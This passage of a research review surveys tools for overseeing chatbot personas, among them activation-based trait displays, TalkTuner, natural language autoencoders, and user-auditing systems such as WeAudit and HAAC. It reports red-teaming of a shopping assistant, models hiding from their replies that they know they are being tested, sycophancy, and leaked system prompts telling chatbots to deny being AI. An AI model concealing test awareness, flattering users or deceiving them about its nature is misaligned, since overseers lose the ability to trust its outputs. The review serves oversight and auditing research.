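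In the second chat, people with a display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people without one (*d* = −0.36). A randomly chosen person with a display would therefore have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if displays made no difference. Errors were also smaller with the updating display than with the fixed one (*d* = −0.32). The first comparison pools the two displays, so it does not establish that the fixed display helps on its own. Together, the two results imply that the updating display reduced errors by roughly 0.5 standard deviations and the fixed one by only 0.2. The displays helped mostly in conversations with the role-player, whose behavior was harder to predict.

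A fixed chart can also mislead, because it describes a persona before anyone has talked to it. Participant P234 used the chart as a guide and rated the assistant as mildly sycophantic after the chat, almost exactly as predicted. But the model's score was far toward the honest end on 10 of the 13 turns.

Only the people without a display grew more confident over the study that they could predict the persona's behavior. Their confidence rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but their ratings did not become more accurate. The rise was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and a rise in one group but not in the others is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between them. If the pattern is real, it is worrying for overseers who test a persona by chatting with it for a few minutes, as the newspaper editor did when she asked her chatbot two questions about a trial.

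### Understanding the persona or reading the chart

All of these comparisons judge answers against the model's internal score, which is also what the display shows. Someone who copied the numbers from the updating display without reading any replies could have made very small errors. The study may therefore measure how well people read the chart as much as how well they understand the persona.

Several details support this objection. The largest improvement (*d* = −0.49) was in the ratings people made before chatting, when they had the chart next to the rating form. The researchers treat that result mainly as a comprehension check. After the chat, the form asked participants to rate each trait's "activation level", the quantity shown in the chart. People without a chart could not know how warm a reply had to be to be rated +4. Participants with the updating display also reported relying on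 it more for their final ratings than those with the fixed chart did.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply have copied the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed only one turn at a time. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that people copied a single reading. But the panel below the chart showed a trait's score at every turn, so a participant could estimate the average by eye without thinking about the replies. The instructions were also looser than this answer implies. By the paper's own account, they did not tell participants whether to rate the beginning, the end or the average of the conversation.

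The problem is clearest with participant P224, who asked the role-player for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 had the updating display but decided to rely on the text instead, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count P224's rating as a large error, although they agree that the replies seemed supportive on the surface.

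P224 may have been right. One of the prompts used to create the empathy vector told the model to be detached and focus only on facts, so the vector may partly separate factual replies from emotional ones. Practical advice about audiobook work could then score as unempathetic even if the chatbot phrased it kindly. The empathy score was also well below zero in another participant's conversation about politics and retirement savings, where few people would expect much emotional language.

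The score's sign may also be misleading, because the formula puts the average unempathetic and empathetic replies exactly 1 apart but doesn't ensure that zero falls between them. In the worked example above, the average unempathetic reply, (1, 1), has a score of 6/20, or 0.3, which the display would label "empathetic". The average empathetic reply has a score of 1.3. With different numbers, both averages could be negative, so a negative score may not mean that a reply was colder than neutral. The check against Claude's prompts doesn't rule this out, because scores can rise in a straight line with the intended level wherever zero is.

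People who had never seen the chart could help settle the question by rating the replies in P224's conversation. The researchers' human check covered system prompts and did not compare the scores with anyone's independent judgment of the replies. Without that comparison, the increase in error during the first chat is also ambiguous. After participants had spent 10 minutes reading the persona's replies, their ratings were further from the score. They may have been poor judges, or the score may measure something other than what a reader would call empathy or honesty.

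Another participant's experience better supports the score. P146 had the fixed chart, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic, but found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The updated score, which P146 never saw, had dropped to −0.65 after a question about retirement accounts and stayed low for the next nine turns. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate how people used the display, so they can't be used to estimate how often people's ratings match the scores.

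An internal score could still be useful to an overseer when it disagrees with the text. Karny and colleagues worry that a model may put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy without this showing in its reply. A score might detect such a shift early, but the study did not test whether low scores predicted worse replies later. Until someone tests this, a sudden swing is best used as a reason to read that part of the conversation. One click in the panel leads to the message before the swing.

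### What limits the display in practice

The display responded least to one of the traits that overseers have most reason to watch. Before the 2026 study, the researchers simulated conversations with some messages designed to bring out a particular trait, and measured how much that trait's score rose.

| Trait the message was meant to bring out | Rise in score, assistant | Rise in score, role-player |
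| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathetic | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Robotic | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Sophisticated | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Romantic | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Toxic | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Sycophantic | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The sycophancy score hardly changed for the assistant. The messages may not have made the model more sycophantic, or they may have done so without the score detecting it. Either way, a teacher could not rely on the chart to show that an AI tutor had started praising wrong answers, because a short wedge may mean only that the score is insensitive.

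The results also come from one small open model. Each new model needs its own trait vectors, and the software, like Wang's probe, works only if the operator has access to the model's activations. The teachers' website described earlier might be able to use a display like this with the small Llama model if it ran the model on its own computers, but not with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten minutes is also a short conversation. Other researchers have measured personas drifting over 100 turns, and people may talk to a companion chatbot for months.

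### TalkTuner and the model's picture of the user

An earlier display, TalkTuner, shows how a language model represents the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). TalkTuner uses probes that the researchers trained on 13,900 synthetic conversations to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations, and it shows a confidence percentage for each.

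TalkTuner also lets users change the attributes it shows. If a user sets gender to "male", the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations while the model writes, and the chatbot answers again. The trait sliders on the teachers' site, by contrast, only add text to a prompt. To test TalkTuner's controls, Chen and colleagues asked 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings at least 93% of the time.

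Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, TalkTuner's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%). Even a wrong estimate could help a user understand the model. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the display showed that the model was treating him as a woman.

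Unlike participants in the MIT studies, users of TalkTuner could check the display against their own age and gender, and they could change a setting and see how the reply changed. Nearly half of them found biased behavior this way. One had asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he lowered the socioeconomic setting, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Another participant noticed that answers became much shorter when the education or socioeconomic setting changed.

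That last finding would matter to a teacher who wants to know whether an AI tutor gives less help to students it assumes are poorly educated. She could rarely tell from chat logs, because students also ask different questions. With TalkTuner, she could ask the same question each time and change only the model's assumptions about the student. However, the controls affect one conversation at a time, so she could demonstrate the bias but not remove it for her class.

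The study is weak evidence about people without technical training, because most participants had a background in science or technology and nearly half held doctorates. It also did not measure whether the display helped them judge the chatbot more accurately. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. They would probably be more uneasy if a teacher or moderator could also see the guesses.

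### Tools that put internal activity into words

The MIT display and TalkTuner can show only the traits that their designers chose in advance. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool from Anthropic, describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences and need no preset list of traits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool consists of two copies of the model. The first turns a set of activations into a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the principle that the second copy can succeed only if the description contains the right information.

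The descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, but its replies did not mention this. A counselor or a moderator could read such a description without learning to read a chart.

People could also easily believe a wrong description. Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being faithful. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that they can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model that the tool reads.

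Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 3, 2026 statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, that improving, evaluating and deploying monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. When Anthropic's researchers use natural language autoencoders, they check what the autoencoders' descriptions suggest by using other interpretability methods and varying the prompt. An author or a volunteer moderator would usually have only the persona's replies to check the descriptions against.

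## Experiments with ordinary users as auditors

An overseer who can see only a persona's replies can still learn a lot about it by choosing what to ask. Researchers call it user auditing when the people who use an AI system test it this way and report what seems wrong.

Ordinary users were auditing software before today's chatbots existed. In 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for harmful bias in the program that cropped users' photos. In 2022, Lam and colleagues introduced IndieLabel, which let people without technical training audit a program that classified the sentiment of texts. The user labeled a small number of examples, and the software estimated how that person would have labeled the rest (Park, Barreto and colleagues, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). This method works for a program that gives each text in a fixed collection a single label. A persona can receive any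 question and give any answer, so its auditors also have to think of what to ask and explain what is wrong with the reply.

### From noticing a problem to reporting it

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a website, *WeAudit*, to help with both tasks. Its users audited Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Image generators fail differently from chatbots, but the steps from a suspicion to a usable report are much the same.

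Before building the website, the researchers watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful images. All of them had trouble saying what was wrong with an image, even when they sensed that something was. One noticed that the "poor people" in the generated images all dressed alike but could not explain why this was a problem. The researchers also interviewed seven developers who had already involved users in testing. The developers wanted user reports to state what the user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom.

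WeAudit divides an audit into six steps: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. The auditor enters a description, looks at the images it produces and considers whether they could harm anyone. The site can show the results of two descriptions side by side, keeps a history of earlier descriptions, and offers 50 worked examples from expert audits. The auditor then fills in a report form, describing what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like with the problem fixed. The suggested fix often makes the complaint clearer, even though developers may not adopt it. The report goes to a forum for discussion, and other people verify it by saying whether they understand why the auditor found the images harmful.

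In the main study, 45 students from two university classes audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could use the forum for three more weeks. They submitted 164 reports. On average, they took more than 12 minutes to submit their first and tried five sets of descriptions per report.

About three-quarters of the reports compared the results of different descriptions. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The same method works on a persona. For example, a teacher can ask an AI tutor the same question in textbook English and again with spelling mistakes, then compare the help it gives. But WeAudit showed several images for each description, while a chatbot normally gives one reply at a time. The teacher would therefore need to repeat both versions several times before attributing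 any difference to the spelling.

The students mostly looked for the same kinds of harm. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags they used to mark affected groups, and no report combined education with disability, or income with age. Students who viewed more worked examples reported more problems for each description they tried (a correlation of 0.77). But they often submitted close variations on those examples, so the examples may have made reporting easier without helping students find new kinds of problems.

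The verification step had a more serious weakness. The researchers paid 84 people online to check the reports, and on average about 80% of a report's checkers understood the harm it described. A few reports made sense to everyone on the research team but not to most of their checkers. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people in marginalized groups that had few members among the checkers. An operator who kept only the complaints that most people understood could lose the local knowledge that a community needs its moderators for.

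Ten industry practitioners who test generative AI then reviewed the students' reports. They all found the reports useful for understanding the harms that users perceived, and several singled out the explanations of why an image was harmful and to whom. One liked a checkbox that let students mark a problem as relevant to their own identity without giving demographic details. Others valued the forum because surprised comments could help them decide which problems to fix first, and students gave reasons when they disagreed. But dozens of reports were hard to interpret. The researchers think this was partly because the students had no particular use for the images in mind. That may be less of a problem with a persona, because its role suggests what a good reply should do.

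The study had no comparison group without WeAudit, so it can't show how much the website improved the audits.

### What changes when AI helps the auditors

Park and colleagues, who included several of WeAudit's designers, did make such a comparison. Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), kept WeAudit's basic steps and added AI assistance. The persona being audited was a shopping assistant that the researchers had built on Google's Gemini 2.5 with a short system prompt.

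Three AI tools help the auditor. The Scenario Generator suggests messages likely to make the assistant fail, such as a request for supplements to replace a mother's unaffordable medication. The Detector checks the conversation for eight types of possible failure, including invented product claims, bias, manipulation and overconfidence. The Report Generator drafts the report. Auditors can edit or reject whatever the tools produce.

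In February 2026, 71 students audited the assistant for 12 minutes with these tools and 12 minutes without them. About half had the tools first.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
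| Exchanges rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Together, the students recorded one successful attack per 77 minutes of work without the tools and one per 17 minutes with them. However, 35 of the 71 students had no success either way, and six did worse with the tools. Each student tried a wider range of strategies with the tools, but the class as a whole covered every strategy and type of failure even without them.

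Students who were short of ideas found the Scenario Generator the most useful. Its messages succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 13% for messages students wrote themselves while they had the tools, but this difference could be due to chance. Six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One used a few of the AI's messages and then began writing new ones in the same style.

The success rates are based on students' own conclusions about whether their attacks had worked, which another model, GPT-5.2, extracted from their notes and final reports. Nobody outside the study judged the conversations. When the Report Generator was available, students submitted 150 of 160 reports exactly as it had drafted them, so some of the conclusions that GPT-5.2 attributed to students may have been the Report Generator's. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may have changed how students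 judged the replies as well as how well they attacked. They suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges that students had with the tools available. Students recorded a different type of failure in only 11 of these, and a different severity in 53. But only 51 of the 310 attacks counted as successful, so in at least 224 of the flagged exchanges, the student's notes and report did not amount to a finding that the assistant had failed. Either the Detector raised many false alarms, as some students complained, or students accepted its labels without deciding whether they agreed. The researchers did not examine the disagreements between students and the Detector in detail.

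The severity ratings have a similar problem. With AI help, students rated 133 exchanges as high or critical, more than twice the number of successful attacks. Without help, they also gave more of these ratings (35) than they had successful attacks (11), so they may have been rating how bad a failure would have been if it had occurred.

A tool like the Detector could save an expert time, but it could also replace the judgment the operator wanted from her. None of its eight types clearly covers a simulated patient who confides too soon, so a counselor who only confirmed or dismissed its flags might never report the problem. One student admitted not spending much time "actually thinking" about the reports when the AI helped. The counselor could write down her own verdict before looking at the Detector's flags.

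The results may not apply to people without technical training. All 71 students came from one university course, and 46 of them were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering, though most had never tried to make a chatbot fail before. They tested mainly single messages, so the study provides little evidence about failures that develop over a long conversation. Because the students were trying to provoke failures, their success rate does not indicate how often ordinary shoppers would encounter one.

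Four practitioners who evaluate AI at or with the same e-commerce platform then tried the system and explored a dashboard of the students' results. They found the overview useful but needed more information before they could act on it. They wanted to know what the students had and had not tested and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix, and they wanted evidence that the AI tools were reliable and up to date. One warned that AI-written attacks can "converge upon averages", leaving unusual problems unexplored. One prioritized the most common type of failure and another the most severe, while a third would report any privacy or fairness problem, however rare.

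### Auditing the instructions instead of the replies

Auditors can also read a persona's system prompt, if they can get hold of it. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from public collections of leaked and published prompts. Some contained instructions whose problems are obvious without technical knowledge. One instruction was "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another was to work a user's personal information into replies without explaining that the chatbot had access to it.

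An AI model first marked passages that seemed to protect users or work against them. It sorted these passages under eight headings, such as honesty about being an AI, privacy, and respect for the user's choices. Six trained annotators then reviewed its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts labeled a passage harmful only if all three agreed. They applied 2,346 protective labels and 74 harmful ones. All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, but 34 also had at least one that worked against users.

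The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, and several of these concern a chatbot's character. One prompt told the model to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being", and another told it never to end a conversation or suggest ending it. The harm from such an instruction depends on who talks to the persona, and a counselor or teacher may know more about those users than an expert who has only the prompt.

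A system prompt with many protective instructions does not necessarily protect users well. Between 2024 and late 2025, the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15 to 38, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 to over 30,000 characters, so the number per page fell. A product may also fail to follow its instructions, or rely on protections that come from the model's training and are not in its prompt. Lin and colleagues could not be sure that the leaked prompts were the versions in use, and 38 of the 88 appeared in only one of the collections they searched. They also did not test whether ordinary users would have labeled the passages the same way.

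Many personas have system prompts short enough for a layperson to read. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 prompts, of which 1,107 set up a chatbot for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. These averaged about 2,800 characters, or roughly a page, and over 40% of their text segments dealt with the chatbot's role and identity.

Lin and colleagues also surveyed 109 people about system prompts after showing them real examples. Nearly 90% wanted more transparency, and participants cared most about privacy and freedom from bias. They also wanted some control over the prompts, but the kind of control they considered meaningful depended on what an instruction governed. These stated wishes don't show whether people would read a published prompt or spot a problem in it.

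A published prompt can also go out of date quickly. On July 9, 2025, xAI edited the public prompt of its chatbot Grok to remove a line encouraging well-supported but politically incorrect claims, and three days later it added a similar line.

*Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) presents a tool that tests whether models follow custom instructions, the preferences that people can save in ChatGPT and similar products. An AI auditor reads an instruction, holds several conversations with the model, and flags those in which the model seems to disobey. In a test on 65 instructions that people had shared on Reddit, the auditor flagged at least one conversation for 85% of them.

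Two people then checked the flagged conversations. Both saw a violation in 22% of them and at least one did in 48%, so neither saw one in more than half. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. The confirmed violations often involved complicated instructions, such as one that called for short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others.

Some of the flags came from unfair tests, in which the auditor asked the model to go against its instruction. In one test, the instruction was to use Australian spelling, and the auditor asked the model to reproduce American spellings exactly. In another, the instruction called for concise replies, and the auditor asked for three paragraphs. The model complied both times, which is reasonable when the same person wrote the instruction and the request. With a persona, the operator writes the instruction and a user makes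 the request, so complying could be a failure.

Clark and colleagues left out instructions that asked the model to play a role, so their results are only indirect evidence about personas. Running the tool also takes programming skill, though an expert who can't program could check the flagged conversations.

### Testing the product that people use

Offscript tested its model through an API, which lets a developer's program send requests directly to the model. ChatGPT's website adds software between the user and the model, which can change the results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions from nine standard tests through the API and the website within seconds of each other. They asked each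 question five times, with memory and personalization turned off.

All seven chatbots scored lower on the website than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and their answers varied slightly more from one attempt to the next. Some of the largest gaps were in a test of sycophancy, which used pairs of posts about personal conflicts. The second post in each pair reversed who was in the wrong, so a model that sided with the writer both times was agreeing with whoever was asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better on this test through the API, so an engineer who tested it only that way would have greatly underestimated how often it flattered people on the website.

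Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behavior by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. This made the answers about as variable as the website's but barely changed the gap in scores. Adjusting the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. The website may add other instructions or processing that outsiders cannot see. The researchers also could not confirm that the provider ran the same model on the website and through the API.

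These experiments compared the providers' own products, so their figures don't apply directly to a persona on a Discord server or a school's website. Many of these personas use the API, but the operator's software may add memory, documents or filters that an engineer's test of the model would miss. A custom GPT runs inside ChatGPT, so testing through the API is even less informative. The most reliable place to test a persona is the app or channel where people use it.

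Talking to a persona as a user suits non-technical overseers, who usually have no other way to test it. However, the persona may remember an overseer's earlier conversations, or her account may have permissions that ordinary users lack. She can avoid both problems by using a new account with ordinary permissions.

### From a report to a repair

None of these studies tracked a reported problem through to a fix. Practitioners who read the WeAudit reports described how they could use them, but the reports were about a product they didn't work on. Deng and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs leaves the company to decide whether to act. They also suspect that developers who prioritize the most surprising problems may be trying more to avoid bad publicity than to help the people affected.

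In the system prompts that Lin and colleagues collected, the share of products with at least one harmful instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 29% in the last. But the researchers grouped products by date and did not track individual complaints, so the decline is not evidence that complaints led to repairs.

To fix a problem, someone first has to find its cause. One of the practitioners who tried HAAC immediately asked whether the failures came from the model or from a missing filter. Suppose a Discord moderator reports that a community bot has insulted a new member. If an instruction to tease people caused the insult, the operator can rewrite the bot's system prompt. Otherwise, the operator may need to add a filter or choose another model, which could take much longer. The moderator can help by saving the whole conversation, since the insult alone may not show what caused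 it.

The operator then needs to repeat the test that found the problem. Park and colleagues suggest saving the full sequence of messages from every successful attack, its context, why the result was judged a failure, and the versions of the systems involved. An engineer could rerun these tests whenever the persona changes. The moderator could do the same by hand from a list of saved messages, but a few good replies could be luck. A bot that insults people in three tries out of ten will still behave well five times in a row about one time in six.

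## Studies of experts writing behavior rules in plain language

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* that people without AI training used trial and error to rewrite persona instructions that caused problems. Participants also generalized from single cases, and could decide whether an instruction worked after seeing one good or bad reply.

The finding is now partly out of date, because the models of early 2023 were much worse at following instructions than today's. But some of the difficulty came from the people writing the rules. A better model can't supply a judgment that an expert has never put into words, or make her test a rule on more than one conversation. Later studies with stronger models found that people still had trouble with both.

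### Labels, keywords or prompts

One of these later studies, *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), compared prompts with two older ways of telling software what a person wants. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, could not program. Each imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control drew many comments, and built filters to remove the unwanted ones. Although the study tested filters rather than personas, an overseer needs the same skill to write an instruction for an LLM judge or a rule that applies only in certain situations.

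Participants first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", to serve as the standard for their own filters. On average, they removed 35. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. In one tool they labeled more comments, and a small statistical model learned from the labels. In another they wrote keyword rules, such as removing any comment that contained both an insult and the name of a political party. In the third they described unwanted comments in plain language, and GPT-4 applied the description.

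Average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point among the three kinds of filter. But the GPT-4 prompts caught more of the unwanted comments, with recall 23 points higher than the keyword rules and about 21 points higher than the labels. Their precision did not differ significantly from either. Their F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 and 0.14 higher than those of the other two.

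GPT-4 had higher recall than the keyword rules but was no more accurate overall, so it must also have removed more comments that the participant wanted to keep. If 35 of 100 comments are unwanted, a recall 23 points higher means catching about eight more of them and wrongly removing about eight more of the others. This might be acceptable to a moderator who hates missing an insult, but not to one who has to justify each removal.

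Participants read an average of 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 127 for keywords and 133 for labels. Their prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average, and barely improved after that. Participants kept adding new categories of unwanted comment but seldom narrowed existing ones, which many found harder.

When participants tried to refine a prompt, they often couldn't tell what was wrong with it. One couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish real threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill". Another didn't know why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". A third pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Participants often focused on a few misjudged comments and reworded the prompt until GPT-4 got those right, much as people had done in 2023.

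Participants had no clear favorite among the tools. They found labeling easiest when they could recognize an unwanted comment but not define it, keywords easiest for a specific topic, and prompts easiest for a general preference they could already state. Labeling was also the least frustrating. Some participants used the prompt box for all three methods by entering word lists or sample comments in it. Wang and colleagues suggest a tool in which people label a few examples and a model proposes a prompt that fits the labels. This would suit an expert like the counselor, who can recognize when a simulated patient seems unrealistic more easily than she can describe how a realistic one would behave.

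### Turning a complaint into a rule

Google researchers had already built a tool for chatbots that starts from a person's reaction to a reply (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023, *ConstitutionMaker*). Before designing it, they watched eight designers and software engineers write rules for chatbots of their choice. The participants found it hard to put a reaction into words, such as "it didn't introduce itself", and then to turn those words into an instruction that specified what the chatbot should do and when.

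ConstitutionMaker shows three possible replies at every turn of a conversation. The user can praise, criticize or rewrite one. For praise and criticism, a model suggests three reasons, and the user picks one or writes another. The software turns the reason into a rule and adds it to the chatbot's prompt. The user can then rewind the conversation and see whether the new replies are better.

Fourteen professionals at a large technology company tried the tool on a travel chatbot and a meal-planning chatbot. They also used a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and gave them no help writing rules. They wrote an average of 6.8 rules per chatbot with the full tool and 4.4 with the simpler version, and 12 of the 14 preferred the full tool. With the simpler version, they mostly wrote rules after the chatbot had done something wrong. With the full tool, which let them compare three replies,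 they also noticed good qualities worth keeping.

Of the 40 rules that came from praise, 37 began with a reason the model had suggested, but participants wrote their own reason for 20 of the 28 rules that came from criticism. If this holds for other experts, an operator who wants to learn what an expert knows should pay most attention to her complaints.

Some rules were too vague to guide a reply, such as "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", which a participant wrote with the simpler version. Rules from the full tool were occasionally too narrow, and in both versions some rules contradicted each other. Participants felt their rules guided the chatbot better with the full tool (5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 with the simpler version), but Petridis and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot obeyed them. All 14 participants had written prompts before, so the study can't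 show how the tool would work for a complete beginner.

Stanford researchers adapted the method for mental health counselors, who used it to create simulated patients for novices to practice on. In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) give the tool's model a worked example that follows a complaint from beginning to end. In the example, the simulated patient has been losing sleep and feels like a failure. When the helper insists that the patient is a great and capable person, the patient thanks the helper, agrees with everything and feels much better.

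The counselor complains that the patient agreed too quickly, because a few kind words don't cheer a troubled person up at once. The model should turn this complaint into a general rule: "When someone gives you encouraging words, you respond with hesitancy" and doubt the praise. The software adds the rule to the patient's prompt. The counselor then rewinds to the helper's message and asks for a new reply. In the example, a suitable reply is "I don't know... Am I really a great person?"

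The complaint was about one reply, but the rule covers every encouraging message in later conversations. The tool saves the counselor from having to generalize, which people in the earlier studies found difficult. It also creates a risk, because the model must now classify messages as encouraging or not.

### Whether the simulated patient follows its rules

In an early test, GPT-4 sometimes decided wrongly. Six peer counselors first created patients with the tool. Four of the researchers then held 16 conversations with four of these patients and rated all 276 replies on how well they followed the rules and suited the conversation. They judged 55 replies (20%) less than satisfactory, an average of between three and four per conversation.

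Some of these replies applied a rule in the wrong situation. For example, a patient would hesitate although nobody had offered encouragement. Others failed to satisfy several rules at once, especially when the rules were long or numerous. The 55 also include replies that broke no rule but sounded unnatural, such as one that said "Hi" in the middle of a conversation, so the share that broke a rule was somewhat below 20%. Only one researcher rated each reply, and none of the four was judging as an experienced counselor.

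Louie and colleagues responded by adding a checking step before each reply reaches the user. GPT-4 turns each rule into yes-or-no questions. For example, a rule to use short sentences and avoid words such as "anxious" becomes one question about sentence length and another about vocabulary. GPT-4 also adds a few questions of its own about whether the reply fits the conversation. It then answers each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and rewrites the reply if any answer is "no". Without the "not applicable" option, a rule that the simulated patient should doubt praise could lead GPT-4 to add that doubt when nobody has praised the patient.

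To test the check, the researchers picked 40 moments from counselors' conversations where GPT-4 had made one of these errors. They generated new replies with and without it, and three expert counselors ranked them. The checked reply followed the rules better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%, and the other 60% were ties. The share of awkward replies fell from 15% to 2.5%.

The benefit was smaller in ordinary conversation. At 50 randomly chosen moments, the checked reply followed the rules better 14% of the time and worse 4% of the time. At 34 of the 50, every version the researchers tested gave the same reply. An operator would have to decide whether that gain is worth extra calls to the model and slower answers. The check also relies on the same model that made the mistakes. If GPT-4 misinterprets what the counselor means by encouragement when it writes a reply, it can make the same mistake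 when it checks that reply.

In the main study, 25 counselors used the finished tool. They ranged from doctoral students and volunteers on a peer support platform to a former crisis agency director with 25 years in the post. Counselors in the early test had been unsure what a "realistic" patient was, because real patients differ so much. The researchers therefore asked each of the 25 to recreate a difficult case from memory, so that they had a specific patient to compare the simulation with.

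The counselors first described the case in writing and talked for 10 minutes to a patient based only on this description. The patient was usually too articulate and too willing to accept help, even when a counselor had described the person as "reluctant" or "not talkative". The counselors then had 30 minutes to refine the patient with rules. They created 123 rules, typically five per patient. Fourteen of the 25 patients got a rule about mistrusting help at first, and 14 got one about keeping replies short and not sharing too much. These counselors had real cases in mind, and they often made the same complaint as the hypothetical counselor whose patient confided after two friendly questions.

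The counselors rated both patients on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the counselors knew which patient had their rules, the researchers also had five of them read transcripts of all 25 pairs without knowing which was which. The table shows how much higher each group rated the patients with rules.

| Quality | Gain in creators' ratings | Gain in readers' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentic | 0.80 | 0.31 |
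| Stayed in role | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Resembled the past case (creators) or a typical case (readers) | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Reproduced the challenges of the case (creators) or challenged the counselor (readers) | 1.00 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Ready to use in training | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Worth recommending to novices | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The rules seem to have helped, but less than their creators thought. The creators had also spent three times as long with the second patient, and had always met it after the first. The readers' agreement on which patient was better was low, at 0.05 to 0.23 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. They often noticed the same behavior but valued it differently. For example, two readers saw that the rules made one patient less quick to resolve its problems. One liked this because it gave the helper more to explore, while the other found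 the patient formulaic and robotic.

The rules also conflicted between counselors. Twelve patients had rules to look for solutions, and three had rules not to. Both kinds of patient exist, so an operator should ask what each expert had in mind before merging their rules into one persona.

Some counselors struggled to get the patient to follow their rules. One found that the patient "didn't always follow" the feedback and complained again, and the tool added a rule almost identical to the last. Adding similar rules may make the problem worse, because GPT-4 had trouble with many rules at once. Checking whether the existing rule was unclear or the model was failing to follow it would have been better, but the tool did not help counselors do this.

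The model in this study dates from November 2023, and a current one would probably make fewer such errors. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often today's personas ignore their instructions. Measuring that requires transcripts of deployed chatbots and the instructions they received.

### Rules on a map of cases

A model can fail to follow a rule that begins with "if" by misjudging when the rule applies, or by recognizing the situation and still doing the wrong thing. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rule that tells a chatbot to recommend expert advice when a user asks a medical question. The rule's author may have been thinking only of people who want advice about their own health, while the model may apply it to any question about medicine, and nobody could see this difference by reading the rule.

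Policy Projector, a tool built at Apple, lets people inspect the "if" part of a rule separately. It plots cases, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply, as points on a map, with similar cases close together. The person writing the rule then defines a concept with a name and a short description, and a language model marks the cases that match. A rule connects one or more concepts to an action, such as blocking a reply, adding a warning or removing something. One rule for a chatbot that summarizes messages is that if a message contains both violence and graphic details, the summary should leave out the graphic details.

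The counselor could use such a map to check her rule about encouragement. She would define the concept as "the student praises or reassures the patient" and read the messages the model marked. If they included neutral remarks such as "okay, go on", she could correct the definition before deciding how the patient should react. She could also look in the unmarked parts of the map for situations none of her rules covered. Someone who writes rules only in response to complaints has no comparable way to find them.

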